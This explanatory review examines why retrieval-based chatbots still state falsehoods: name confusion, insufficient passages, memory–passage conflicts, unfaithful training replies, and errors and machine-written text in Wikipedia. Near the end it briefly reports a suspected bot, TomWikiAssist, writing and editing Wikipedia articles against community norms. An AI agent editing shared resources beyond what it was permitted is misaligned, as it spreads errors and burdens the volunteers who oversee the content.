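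*Grounded Continuation* (2026) gives the best evidence in favour of a separate stage. It tested a checker for long conversations with five models, including GPT-4o, on questions about facts supplied in the input, some of which later changed. On questions that needed one fact, accuracy across models ranged from 46% to 95% with retrieval and from 94% to 98% with the checker, so the best model could improve only slightly. On questions that linked several facts, accuracy rose from 4–13% to 64–74%. A separate stage can therefore still help a strong model when one lookup is not enough. WikiChat left open whether a strong model that already has the right Wikipedia passages makes fewer false claims in conversation when another stage checks its draft, and none of these three studies tested this.

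The delay is now easier to avoid. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a question-answering system that makes seven or eight checks per question. Each check produces a single token and they all run in parallel, so together they take about a quarter of a second on an otherwise idle processor. The system takes about four seconds to generate five longer texts for each question. Most of WikiChat's delay also came from generating text, including the written reasoning that its LLaMA version later omitted.

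## Why do false statements survive retrieval?

FiD-RAG, the most accurate system in the first dialogue experiments, made a false statement in about one reply in thirteen even with Wikipedia passages to draw on. Some errors come from the search, which may return passages that are about the wrong person or lack the fact the reply needs. Others come from the generator, which may rely on its memory instead of the passage or add claims that no passage contains.

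### Several people with one name

If a user asks where Michael Jordan studied, a Wikipedia search may return accurate passages about several men with that name. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) tested what language models do with such passages.

Lee and colleagues began with Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list subjects that share a name. For each name, they looked for two passages about different subjects that had a run of four to nine words in common, which suggested that the passages covered similar topics but weren't copied. A language model then wrote a question that the two passages answered differently, and another model looked for further answers in passages about other subjects with the same name. This produced 36,098 questions, with an average of 2.9 answers each. When they checked 100 questions by hand, they found wrong answers in 4%.

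GPT-4 and Llama-2-7B were asked when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Both were given passages about two senators with that name, Felix Grundy, who served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy, who served from 1929 to 1930. GPT-4 gave each man's full name and dates. Llama-2-7B replied that Senator Grundy served from December 1929 to December 1930 "and again" from October 1829 to July 1838. All the dates are right, but the reply describes the two men as one person.

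Lee and colleagues call this a merged answer and consider it the most harmful of five kinds of reply:

| Kind of reply | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Complete | every answer in the passages, each with the person's distinguishing name |
| Partial | some of the answers, each with the distinguishing name |
| Ambiguous | one answer, with no sign of which person it belongs to |
| Merged | several answers, with nothing to tell the people apart |
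| No answer | none of the answers |

A score that only looks for the right answers would miss the error, because the merged reply about Grundy contains both sets of dates. Lee and colleagues therefore also check for the name:

$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}R(e_i,y)\,R(a_i,y)$$

Here $m$ is the number of people, $a_i$ is the answer for person $i$, and $e_i$ is the part of that person's name that the others do not share, such as "Felix". $R$ is the share of these name parts that occur in the reply $y$. The merged reply contains neither "Felix" nor "Joseph", so it scores 0, while GPT-4's reply scores 1. A reply that gave each senator the other's dates would also score 1, but Lee and colleagues found no such swap in the 600 replies they inspected.

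They tested five models with different sets of up to five passages:

| Model | Right passages only | Right passages and other search results | Search results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Every model scored between 0.70 and 0.80 when given a single right passage. The models could find the fact in each passage, and most of the loss in score came from reading about several people at once. Some of that loss came from leaving out correct answers rather than giving false ones. GPT-3.5, for example, often gave only one of the correct answers.

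At least 84% of the words in the models' answers came from the supplied passages, so checking whether an answer uses its source would fail to catch many of the merged answers. Adding two worked examples to the prompt helped GPT-4 most, raising its share of complete answers from about 38% to 58%, but it made Llama-2-7B worse.

The models date from 2023, and each question came without earlier turns that might have shown which person the user meant.

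### Biographies made of true facts

Longer replies give chatbots more chances to mix people up. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) built AmbigBio, a set of 500 names from Wikipedia shared by an average of 4.6 subjects each. They retrieved five passages for each name and told language models to write a biography from those passages alone, with citations. The passages typically covered about two people with the name.

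Llama-2-13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining the birth year of a swimmer with the death year of a namesake known for American football. Another biography began with the explorer John Hemming, born in 1935, but then gave him the school of one namesake and the physics degree of another.

FActScore, a common measure of accuracy, does not detect this. It splits a text $y$ into a set of short claims, $A_y$, and calculates the share that the reference collection $C$ supports:

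$$\text{FActScore}(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb 1[\,C\text{ supports }a\,]$$

$\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Both biographies score 100% because Wikipedia supports each claim for someone of that name. Citations do not solve the problem either, because each sentence can cite a passage that supports it.

Chiang and Lee changed the score in two ways. They first put claims into groups $A_{y,i}$, so that each group holds the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. They then matched each group to the best-fitting Wikipedia article, $C_i$, and checked its claims against that article only:

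$$\text{D-FActScore}(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_i\sum_{a\in A_{y,i}}\mathbb 1[\,C_i\text{ supports }a\,]$$

The Hemming biography then scores 71%. Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies per model:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People whose facts appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2, 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
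| Llama 2, 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The scores rank the two open models differently. Llama 2 copied more sentences from the passages, which raised its FActScore, but it was worse at telling the people apart. Size made little difference within the Llama family. An automatic version of D-FActScore, which tends to give higher scores than the annotators, gave 86.0% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 86.4% for the 70-billion one.

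ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which scored lowest in AmbigDocs when models were given the right passages. The results probably differ because AmbigDocs penalises omissions, while the biography test penalises only unsupported claims.

WikiChat, the Stanford system, could miss the same kind of error as FActScore. It looks up each claim in a draft separately, so it could accept the claim that "Dick Hanley" died in 1970 because of a passage about the other man with that name.

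Fame mattered less than one might expect, given that common facts displace rarer ones in a chatbot's memory. When the retrieved passages described several people but the biography covered only one, it covered the person with the most Wikipedia page views in 45% to 55% of cases. With two candidates, chance alone would give 50%.

### Passages that lack the answer

A passage can be about the right subject and still not contain the answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which laboratory housed the room that supposedly gave the web's "404" error its number. A passage that explains what the error means is on topic but does not name a laboratory.

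*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient for a question if it contains everything needed to support a definite and plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. The answer need not be true, so software can apply the definition without knowing the right answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

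Joren and colleagues used Gemini's labels to study how models answered three sets of questions. Many questions came with too little evidence, including 55.4% of those in a set where each question requires two to four linked facts.

Retrieved text made the models less willing to decline:

| Model | Declined without passages | Declined with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
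| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of this change is desirable, since a model given the answer should no longer decline. But the models also answered when the text was insufficient. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller open model from Google, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text. The questions with insufficient text may have been harder, though that is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text makes a model more confident.

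A system could decline to answer questions when the text is insufficient, but it would lose many correct answers. The leading models answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess. For others, the text supplied part of the answer and the model's memory supplied the rest. One question was who first voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text named Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse but did not connect the game to the Mickey Mouse series, so the model had to infer the connection.

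Joren and colleagues therefore combined two signals in a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating a probability:

$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 s+\beta_2 c)}}$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 if not, $c$ is the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, and the $\beta$ values come from fitting the formula to past answers. The system declines to answer when the estimated risk passes a chosen limit. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised accuracy by up to about 10% on the questions the system answered. The benefit was uneven, and for Gemma on the questions with linked facts, the fitted weight on sufficiency was zero.

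Even when the text contained enough evidence, the models sometimes failed to give the right answer, and they then usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. Some failed to connect facts from different parts of the text or to do the necessary arithmetic. Training models on examples that ended in "I don't know" did not reliably fix this; the retrained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

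Another option is to search again. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, describe a Google product in which a model reads the retrieved text and a draft answer, lists what is missing and requests another search. For example, to compare the lengths of the two most-watched final episodes of American television series, the system must first identify them as those of *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers*, then look up each running time. It answered 90.1% of 824 such questions correctly, even when it had to choose among four document collections. Google reports accuracy gains of up to 34% over ordinary retrieval, but the product also plans its searches and rewrites its queries, so the gain is not due to the check for missing information alone.

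### Later turns and questions without an answer

In MTRAG's multi-turn conversations, even the best retriever found a much smaller share of the relevant passages for later questions than for opening ones. To separate poor search from poor reading, Katsis and colleagues gave nine language models the passages that people had marked as relevant. Nearly all the models still did worse on later questions. The language model, like the retriever, has to work out what a short follow-up question refers to.

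Extra passages lowered quality further. On 426 questions that needed no more than two passages, a panel of language models compared each answer with one that people had corrected:

| Model | Relevant passages only | Relevant passages and other search results | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

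The people who created the conversations also asked questions whose answers were not in the document collection. A model received full marks on these only if it replied that it did not have the answer. Scores fell sharply, and most models had difficulty detecting that the answer was missing.

Overall accuracy in deciding whether to answer hides this weakness. Given the relevant passages, GPT-4o made the right decision 89% of the time, and most other models scored 86% to 88%. But only about 55 of the 426 questions seem to have had no answer in the collection, so a model that always answered would have scored about 87%. The two smaller Llama models did better on the unanswerable questions because they declined more often. They also declined many answerable questions, so their overall accuracy was only 71% and 78%.

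In a separate evaluation, people rated replies from 1 to 4 on how well they kept to the passages. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B both scored 3.5, compared with 3.8 for the human-corrected answers. For naturalness, GPT-4o scored 4.0 and Llama 3.9, about the same as the corrected answers, so a user could not have relied on a reply's style to tell whether it kept to the passages.

### When memory and passage disagree

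A model may answer from memory even when it receives the right passage. Researchers test which source a model has used by giving it a passage that contradicts what it has learned.

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) describes a way to create such passages automatically. Software selects questions whose answer is a person, organisation, place, date or number, then replaces every occurrence of the answer in the passage with a substitute. If the answer is a named entity, the software also uses Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, to check how well known it is. Researchers can then compare famous substitutes with obscure ones.

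Suppose a passage gives Thierry Henry's birth year as 1977, and the software changes it to 1985. A model that answers "1977" has used its memory instead of the passage. The desired answer in this test is "1985", although it is false, because it shows that the model followed the passage.

*Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024), a review of such tests, concludes that models rely too much on memory. It also identifies weaknesses in the method. A substitute can make a sentence ungrammatical, which may lower performance for reasons unrelated to memory. And if a model never learned the original answer, the altered passage may not conflict with anything it has stored.

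*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gives a different picture for a system that reads many passages at once. The researchers altered some or all of the passages for each question and measured how often the system gave the original answer or the substitute:

| Share of passages altered | Original answer | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67.4% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 27.5% |
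| 75% | 21.9% | 48.8% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 68.1% |

When the passages were evenly divided, the system favoured the original answer. Its memory may have caused this, though awkward wording in the altered passages could have had the same effect. When no passage contained the original answer, the system never gave it, so its memory apparently did not override passages that all agreed.

This agrees with the earlier tests. When Lewis and colleagues swapped their system's copy of Wikipedia, and when K2R received an invented fact about huskies, each system mostly followed the text it was given.

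Following the passage is not always right, because the passage may be wrong or may describe a namesake. Suppose that the passage gives the right answer with probability $p$ and the model's memory with probability $m$, that their errors are independent, and that the two disagree. The odds in favour of the passage are then:

$$\frac{P(\text{passage right})}{P(\text{memory right})}=\frac{p\,(1-m)}{m\,(1-p)}$$

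If the passage is right 95% of the time, and one of the two answers is correct, the chance that it is the passage's answer depends on how good the memory is:

| Memory is right | Chance that the passage has the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 95% |
| 90% of the time | 68% |
| 99% of the time | 16% |

These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why no fixed rule suits every question. For an obscure footballer's birthplace, the model should follow the passage. For the capital of France, it should treat a conflicting passage as probably wrong or about something else. To choose correctly, it needs a good estimate of its own reliability, and many models overestimate it.

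### Training replies that go beyond their source

Some unsupported claims have a simpler origin in the training conversations, where people often went beyond their sources. After auditing the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, Dziri and colleagues trained three models on these conversations, gave each one the right source sentence and had the two linguists from the audit judge 200 of its replies:

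| Who wrote the reply | Wholly unsupported | Partly unsupported | Supported but unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human wizards | 19.7% | 42.3% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 66.0% | 15.2% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 39.6% | 28.9% | 7.1% |
| CTRL | 31.0% | 5.0% | 42.0% |

DoHA is a version of BART that processes the source and the conversation separately. CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with special markers in its input that steer it towards objective, supported statements.

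GPT-2 and DoHA copied the human habit of making unsupported statements and did it more often. GPT-2's replies were wholly unsupported more than three times as often as the wizards'. In the CMU_DoG conversations about films, 66.5% of human replies were at least partly unsupported, compared with 81.5% for GPT-2 and 72.5% for DoHA.

Although CTRL had far fewer unsupported replies than the human wizards, 42% of its replies were supported but did not fit the conversation. Many of these copied large parts of the source sentence without responding to what the other speaker said.

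The models also added different kinds of unsupported content. GPT-2 and DoHA mostly added feelings, opinions and personal experiences, while CTRL avoided these and mostly added factual claims. A reader might dismiss a chatbot's story about its schooldays but believe a factual claim, so a lower rate of unsupported content does not guarantee a similar drop in harmful errors.

Dziri and colleagues suggest several reasons for the exaggeration. All three models chose their words partly at random, which can lead them away from a well-supported reply. During training, a model predicts each word from the correct words before it, but in use it predicts from its own earlier words, so one departure from the source can lead to another. The researchers did not test these explanations.

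If the training replies are part of the problem, better replies should help. For *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) paid workers to repair 5,649 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. The workers rewrote 84.7% of the wizards' replies, using only information from the source sentence but putting it in new words. They also changed 28.1% of the other speaker's lines to keep the conversations coherent. In one conversation, a wizard who originally claimed to love surfing now explains that a bot cannot surf, then describes how surfers ride a wave. When the source doesn't contain the answer to a question, the wizard in the repaired version says so and offers a related fact.

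In a check of 500 repaired replies, 94.4% were faithful to the source, compared with 20.9% in the original conversations. The researchers then trained Google's T5 model on each version and had three people judge each of 200 replies:

| Training of T5 | Unsupported replies | Cooperative (1–4) | Engaging (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 |
| FaithDial | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 |
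| FaithDial with contrasting examples | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.60 |

The ratings for cooperation and engagement cover only replies that the judges considered faithful. The T5 model in the last row also learned to tell good replies from unsupported ones, including replies based on source sentences in which the researchers had swapped a name or a verb. A retriever learns to tell the right passage from misleading ones in a similar way.

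Training on the repaired data also reduced unsupported replies in other conversations. On CMU_DoG, 48.4% of replies were unsupported after training on FaithDial, compared with 68.4% after training on CMU_DoG itself. But the judges found the FaithDial model's faithful replies slightly less cooperative there.

An automatic checker overstated the improvement. It showed T5's rate of unsupported replies falling from 46.5% to 4.3%, but the human judges still found 23.2% of replies unsupported. The researchers had trained the checker on the same original and repaired replies, so it may have learned to recognise the style of the repairs as well as their content.

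T5 received the right source sentence in all these tests, so search errors cannot explain the remaining fifth of unsupported replies. As in the earlier audit, unsupported replies can still be true.

### Training a model without names

FaithDial changes how a model converses but leaves the facts in its memory. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent a model from memorising such facts.

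Before pretraining, software replaced the names of people, places, organisations, works and other entities with placeholders such as "PERSON184". A repeated name kept the same placeholder within a document, but the numbers were unrelated between documents. The model could therefore learn how a sentence about a birthplace works without learning where anyone was born. Dates and numbers stayed in the text, as did about 13% of the names, which the software missed.

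When the model is in use, the same software masks the names in the question and the passages. The model answers with placeholders, and the software puts the names back. Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, one model in each pair on ordinary text and the other on masked text. They then trained each pair further on the test tasks.

The masking removed nearly all recall from memory. On a set of simple factual questions without any supporting text, accuracy fell from 40.3% to 3.8% for the 3-billion-parameter model. With passages from a keyword search of Wikipedia, however, the masked models did better. These are the results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

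| Test | Ordinary model | Masked model | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 26% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 20% |
| FEVER | 79.6 | 84.2 | 6% |

Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and FEVER contains claims to check against Wikipedia. Cohen and colleagues highlight gains of 20% to 25%, but the gain on FEVER was much smaller.

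The masked model also declined to answer more often, for example on 19% of the Natural Questions, compared with 11% for the ordinary model. In another version of the test, where the models could choose when to search, the masked model searched more often, and its share of unsupported answers on Natural Questions fell from 21.5% to 13.2%. Adding irrelevant or misleading sentences to the evidence lowered the masked model's score from 92.0 to 82.6 and the ordinary model's from 91.2 to 78.5.

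Forgetting may not be the main reason for these gains. When Cohen and colleagues continued training an ordinary model on masked text, its average score on tasks with evidence rose from 43.1 to 46.8, about three quarters of the way to the 48.1 reached by a model trained on masked text from the start. The retrained model lost less than a fifth of its recall. It answered 28.5% of questions correctly from memory, down from 34.1%, while the model trained on masked text from the start answered only 2.9%. Some of the gain may have come from the extra training itself, but the result suggests that a model can learn to use evidence better without losing most of what it knows.

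The experiments used at most 20 billion tokens of pretraining text, far fewer than current chatbots are trained on, and Cohen and colleagues do not know whether the effect would persist at the scale of those chatbots. Some published figures are also hard to reconcile. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the masked model scores 69.2% in one comparison, while no masked model scores above 48.3% in another.

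Memory is also useful when the search fails. The models tested by Joren and colleagues answered at least a third of questions correctly when the retrieved text was insufficient, and some of those answers depended on the models' memory. A chatbot also needs background knowledge to interpret a conversation. If a user calls Elvis Presley "the King", the chatbot has to recognize who that is before it can search for the right article. None of the tests of the masked models involved conversation.

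Placeholders would not solve the problem of shared names either. If the system masked two passages about different men called Michael Jordan together, it would probably give both men the same placeholder, because the software does not work out whom a name refers to. The model would then have to tell the two men apart using only the passages, without drawing on its memory of a basketball player or a computer scientist.

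## Is Wikipedia a good enough source?

A chatbot that keeps closely to the passages it retrieves will repeat any mistakes in them. Most of the dialogue systems described so far took their passages from Wikipedia, which suits this work better than most text collections. But at least 3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict something else in it, and many people and places have no article.

### Why researchers use it

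*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) attributes Wikipedia's wide use as training data to its breadth, curation standards and flexible licence. These qualities also make it useful for retrieval. The licence lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they credit it and share the result on the same terms, so researchers can split articles into passages and publish them. Articles also cite their sources, so readers can check a claim that a chatbot has taken from Wikipedia.

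Researchers can also download all of Wikipedia as it stood on a particular day. WikiChat and Atlas searched the same copy, so differences in the available text could not explain the gap in their accuracy. Two teams that query a web search engine a month apart cannot be sure they are searching the same text.

Wikipedia's division into articles helps keep similar subjects apart. Teaching a language model about new cities can damage its knowledge of others, whereas correcting one city's article leaves the other articles unchanged. When several people share a name, editors usually create a disambiguation page and add a description to each article's title, as in "Jonathan Browning (inventor)". A retrieved passage keeps this description if it includes the article's title.

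These aids work best for people who have their own article. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the aids fail. The article on the gun designer John Browning mentions a half-brother, Jonathan, who was born in 1859. The disambiguation page for Jonathan Browning lists an interior designer, a car executive born in 1959 and the inventor born in 1805, who was the father of both brothers. It omits the half-brother. A chatbot looking up the half-brother's birth year could easily find the other three men and miss the one sentence about him.

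### Old copies and missing subjects

A downloaded copy of Wikipedia starts to go out of date immediately, which is why FiD-RAG described Thierry Henry as Monaco's current manager. Developers can now avoid most of this delay by using Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial service for companies that use Wikipedia's content on a large scale, run by the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation, which also runs Wikipedia. Its *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) lists three options: the latest version of any article on request, a file of each language edition with hourly updates, and a live stream of changes. A dense retriever needs new vectors only for the passages that have changed, as long as its passage encoder stays the same.

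Wikipedia's constant updates make experiments harder to repeat, so Semnani and colleagues used a fixed copy from 1 November 2024. Even the newest copy is out of date on a subject if no volunteer has updated the article.

Gaps in coverage are harder to fix, because someone has to write the missing article. Volunteers choose their own subjects, and editors delete articles on subjects they consider too minor. One volunteer project helped raise the number of women scientists with an article from about 1,600 when it began to over 5,000 by 2016.

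Other subjects fall outside the scope of an encyclopedia. In the training conversations that Komeili and colleagues collected, the speakers who could search the web used 26,192 different pages from 10,895 websites. In one demonstration, their search-based chatbot gave the address and phone number of a pizza restaurant in Princeton, details that Wikipedia is unlikely to contain.

Coverage also varies by language. Wikipedia has more than 65 million articles in over 300 languages, but an edition's article count can be a poor guide to its quality. Unpaid volunteers wrote the Norwegian edition's nearly 700,000 articles, according to Digi.no's *KI-søk kan true Wikipedias modell* (2026). *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automated writing for Wikipedia, reports that software generated over half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. A single user generated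 more than a million articles, of disputed quality, in the Egyptian Arabic edition. The main dialogue experiments were in English, so their results may not carry over to such editions.

### Facts that contradict each other

Semnani and colleagues, from the Stanford group that built WikiChat, estimated how often facts in the English Wikipedia contradict each other. They split the text into short statements that each make one claim. A fact $f$ in a collection $C$ is inconsistent if some set of documents $E$ in the same collection refutes it:

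$$\exists E\subseteq C:\; E\models\neg f$$

Ordinary fact-checking software can stop when it finds a passage that supports a claim, but software looking for contradictions has to keep searching. For example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the French dukedom of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in Wikipedia gave the date as 1492. He was born that year, so an editor may have copied the wrong date. Software that stopped after finding the correct date would miss the error in the table.

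The researchers' system, CLAIRE, uses a language model that alternates between searching Wikipedia and judging what it has found. It can run extra searches to distinguish people or places with similar names, and it can ask for an explanation of an unfamiliar term. It then gives the fact a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent. Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and a manual check confirmed 23 of them. The estimate and its 99% margin of error are:

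$$\frac{23}{700}\approx3.3\%\qquad\qquad 2.576\sqrt{\frac{0.033\times0.967}{700}}\approx1.7\%$$

This gives a range of 1.6% to 5.0%. The true figure could be higher, because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

The share of false facts could be lower than 3.3%, because when two articles disagree, one of them may be right, or higher, because an error that appears in only one place may not contradict anything.

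Contradictions on this scale matter for an accurate chatbot because they are about as common as unsupported claims were in the best version of WikiChat. If that version drew its average of 3.6 claims per reply at random from Wikipedia, about 11% of its replies would contain at least one claim that another part of Wikipedia contradicts ($1-0.967^{3.6}$).

Some of these contradictions resemble the confusions that chatbots produce. The article on the Brazilian architect Oscar Niemeyer said that his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936. Costa's article says that he was born in February 1902, which would make him 34. Niemeyer turned 29 that year, so an editor may have given Niemeyer's age instead of Costa's.

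To see what kinds of contradiction occur, the researchers collected 331 of them from 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important. Numerical contradictions made up 54.7%, and in 42% of those the two figures differed by only one, often in a date. Another 17.5% were logical contradictions, and 6.0% concerned the identity of a person, organisation or place.

The paper also gives figures by subject, from 5.6% for mathematics to 17.7% for history. All are above the overall estimate of 3.3%, so they are probably each subject's share of the contradictions found. If so, they do not show that history articles are less reliable, since history may have more facts to contradict.

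Contradictions within Wikipedia can also distort tests of accuracy. In AmbigQA, a set of questions with answers from Wikipedia, 4.0% of the examples conflicted with something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. In FEVEROUS, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, 7.3% of the claims marked as supported had such a conflict. A system could lose points for a correct answer because the test was based on a different article.

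Software did not detect these contradictions reliably. On a test of 478 facts, 41% of which were inconsistent, CLAIRE was right 69.3% of the time with GPT-4o. Marking every fact as consistent would have scored 59.0%. All the systems tested often confused people with the same name, and so reported contradictions between facts about different people. CLAIRE was more useful as an aid to human editors. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with it than with other tools of their choice, including search engines and chatbots.

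### Live search or a fixed copy

A live web search can find recent facts and subjects that Wikipedia leaves out. Komeili and colleagues compared several ways of finding text, using BART as the generator and five documents per reply. One fixed collection was a copy of Wikipedia, and another held about 109 million English web pages from November 2020, cut into 250 million passages.

The search version wrote a query for Bing, but for this comparison it read the stored copies of the pages that Bing found. It therefore had no fresher text than the fixed web collection. Any advantage had to come from Bing's choice of pages or from the longer extracts, which were 256 tokens per page instead of 100 words. The scores on the validation conversations were:

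| Where the text came from | Perplexity (lower is better) | F1 | Knowledge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.4 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Fixed copy of Wikipedia | 17.1 | 18.0 | 7.0 |
| Fixed copy of the web | 17.4 | 17.9 | 6.8 |
| Bing, reading stored web pages | 16.3 | 17.7 | 7.0 |

The model predicted the human replies somewhat better with Bing, but word overlap was almost the same in all four versions. Wikipedia did at least as well as the much larger web collection, although the people in these conversations had mostly used other sites.

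Crowdworkers rated only two versions, one without retrieval and one with live Bing search. Conversations with the search version scored 3.73 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.64 for the one without retrieval. Nobody rated a version that retrieved from a fixed collection, so the study cannot show whether live search leads to fewer false statements than a copy of Wikipedia.

The searching version also confused related people and works. It credited Bruno Mars with work on Cardi B's song "Bodak Yellow", although the two had collaborated only on other songs, and it attributed one research paper to the people who wrote another on a related subject.

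Searching the open web also relies on less carefully checked sources. Komeili and colleagues warn that websites may contain false or biased information, but add that search engines have been filtering out harmful content for decades.

Machine-written text is now common on the web too. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. They analysed 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 with programs that detect such text, and corrected for the programs' mistakes using texts of known origin and pages from before language models were widely used. The share was 11.6% on the few hundred most central websites, a group that includes Wikimedia's, and 27.5% on the least central ones.

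A chatbot that searches the whole web is likely to encounter more machine-written text than one that searches only well-established sites. But these figures do not measure how often a search returns a bad source, because machine-written text can be accurate and search engines do not choose pages at random.

### Machine-written text in Wikipedia

Wikipedia has contained machine-written text for much of its history. Its first bot was designed to create articles from US census results. Such a bot fills in sentences from a table, but a language model can invent facts. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* reports that detection programs flagged up to 5% of 2,909 new English articles from August 2024 as containing a significant amount of AI-generated text.

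A real citation does not guarantee that the text is right. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes AI-written passages in a Wikipedia article about the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passages cited real German and French sources, but these were off topic, and the French one was about a different species. A chatbot that retrieved these passages could repeat the error and cite a real source for it.

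Editors of the English Wikipedia adopted a stricter rule on language models on 20 March 2026. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) explains that the previous rule had only banned using them to write new articles from scratch. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, the new rule prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content". Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2 and describes two exceptions. Editors may use a model to copyedit their own writing if the model adds no content, and to translate an article into English if they know the original language well enough to check the result.

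Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the rule, was concerned about AI agents, which can edit around the clock and cause far more disruption than a person. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others.

The rule is hard to enforce because some people naturally write like a language model. Under the guidelines, reviewers should not act on writing style alone, and a high score from a detection program is not enough for speedy deletion. So volunteers still have to check individual claims against their cited sources.

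Wikipedia's sources may also be machine-written. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia had more than 30,000 references to 2,187 French-language news sites that Next, a French news outlet, had identified as largely AI-generated. Next and Wikimédia France, which supports Wikipedia in France, have since formed a partnership around a moderation tool for such sites (Truong, *IA et faux médias*, 2026).

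A false claim on Wikipedia can also end up with a citation to a source that copied it from Wikipedia. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) mentions cases documented as early as 2009 in which the press repeated a made-up claim from Wikipedia, and Wikipedia later presented it as verified. A chatbot could start the same cycle by giving a Wikipedia error to someone who then publishes it.

Revising accurate articles with a language model may also cause problems. Simulations in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) suggested that retrieval systems may become less accurate when they use pages that a language model has revised.

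### Payments from AI companies and visits from readers

AI companies use Wikipedia both to train models and to answer questions. In January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time, alongside Google and several smaller companies. They get more data, and get it faster, than they could by copying web pages, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity*. The terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Wikipedia's costs these deals cover.

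Human traffic to Wikipedia has fallen by 8% while visits from AI bots have grown, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's cofounder, told AFP in June 2026 that the fall was "meaningful" but "not a disaster". Wikipedia depends on donations, so its income does not directly follow its traffic. Wales wanted AI companies to pay their "fair share" of the server costs and said Wikipedia was starting to block those that misbehaved. He did not trust AI to edit articles directly, but thought it could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

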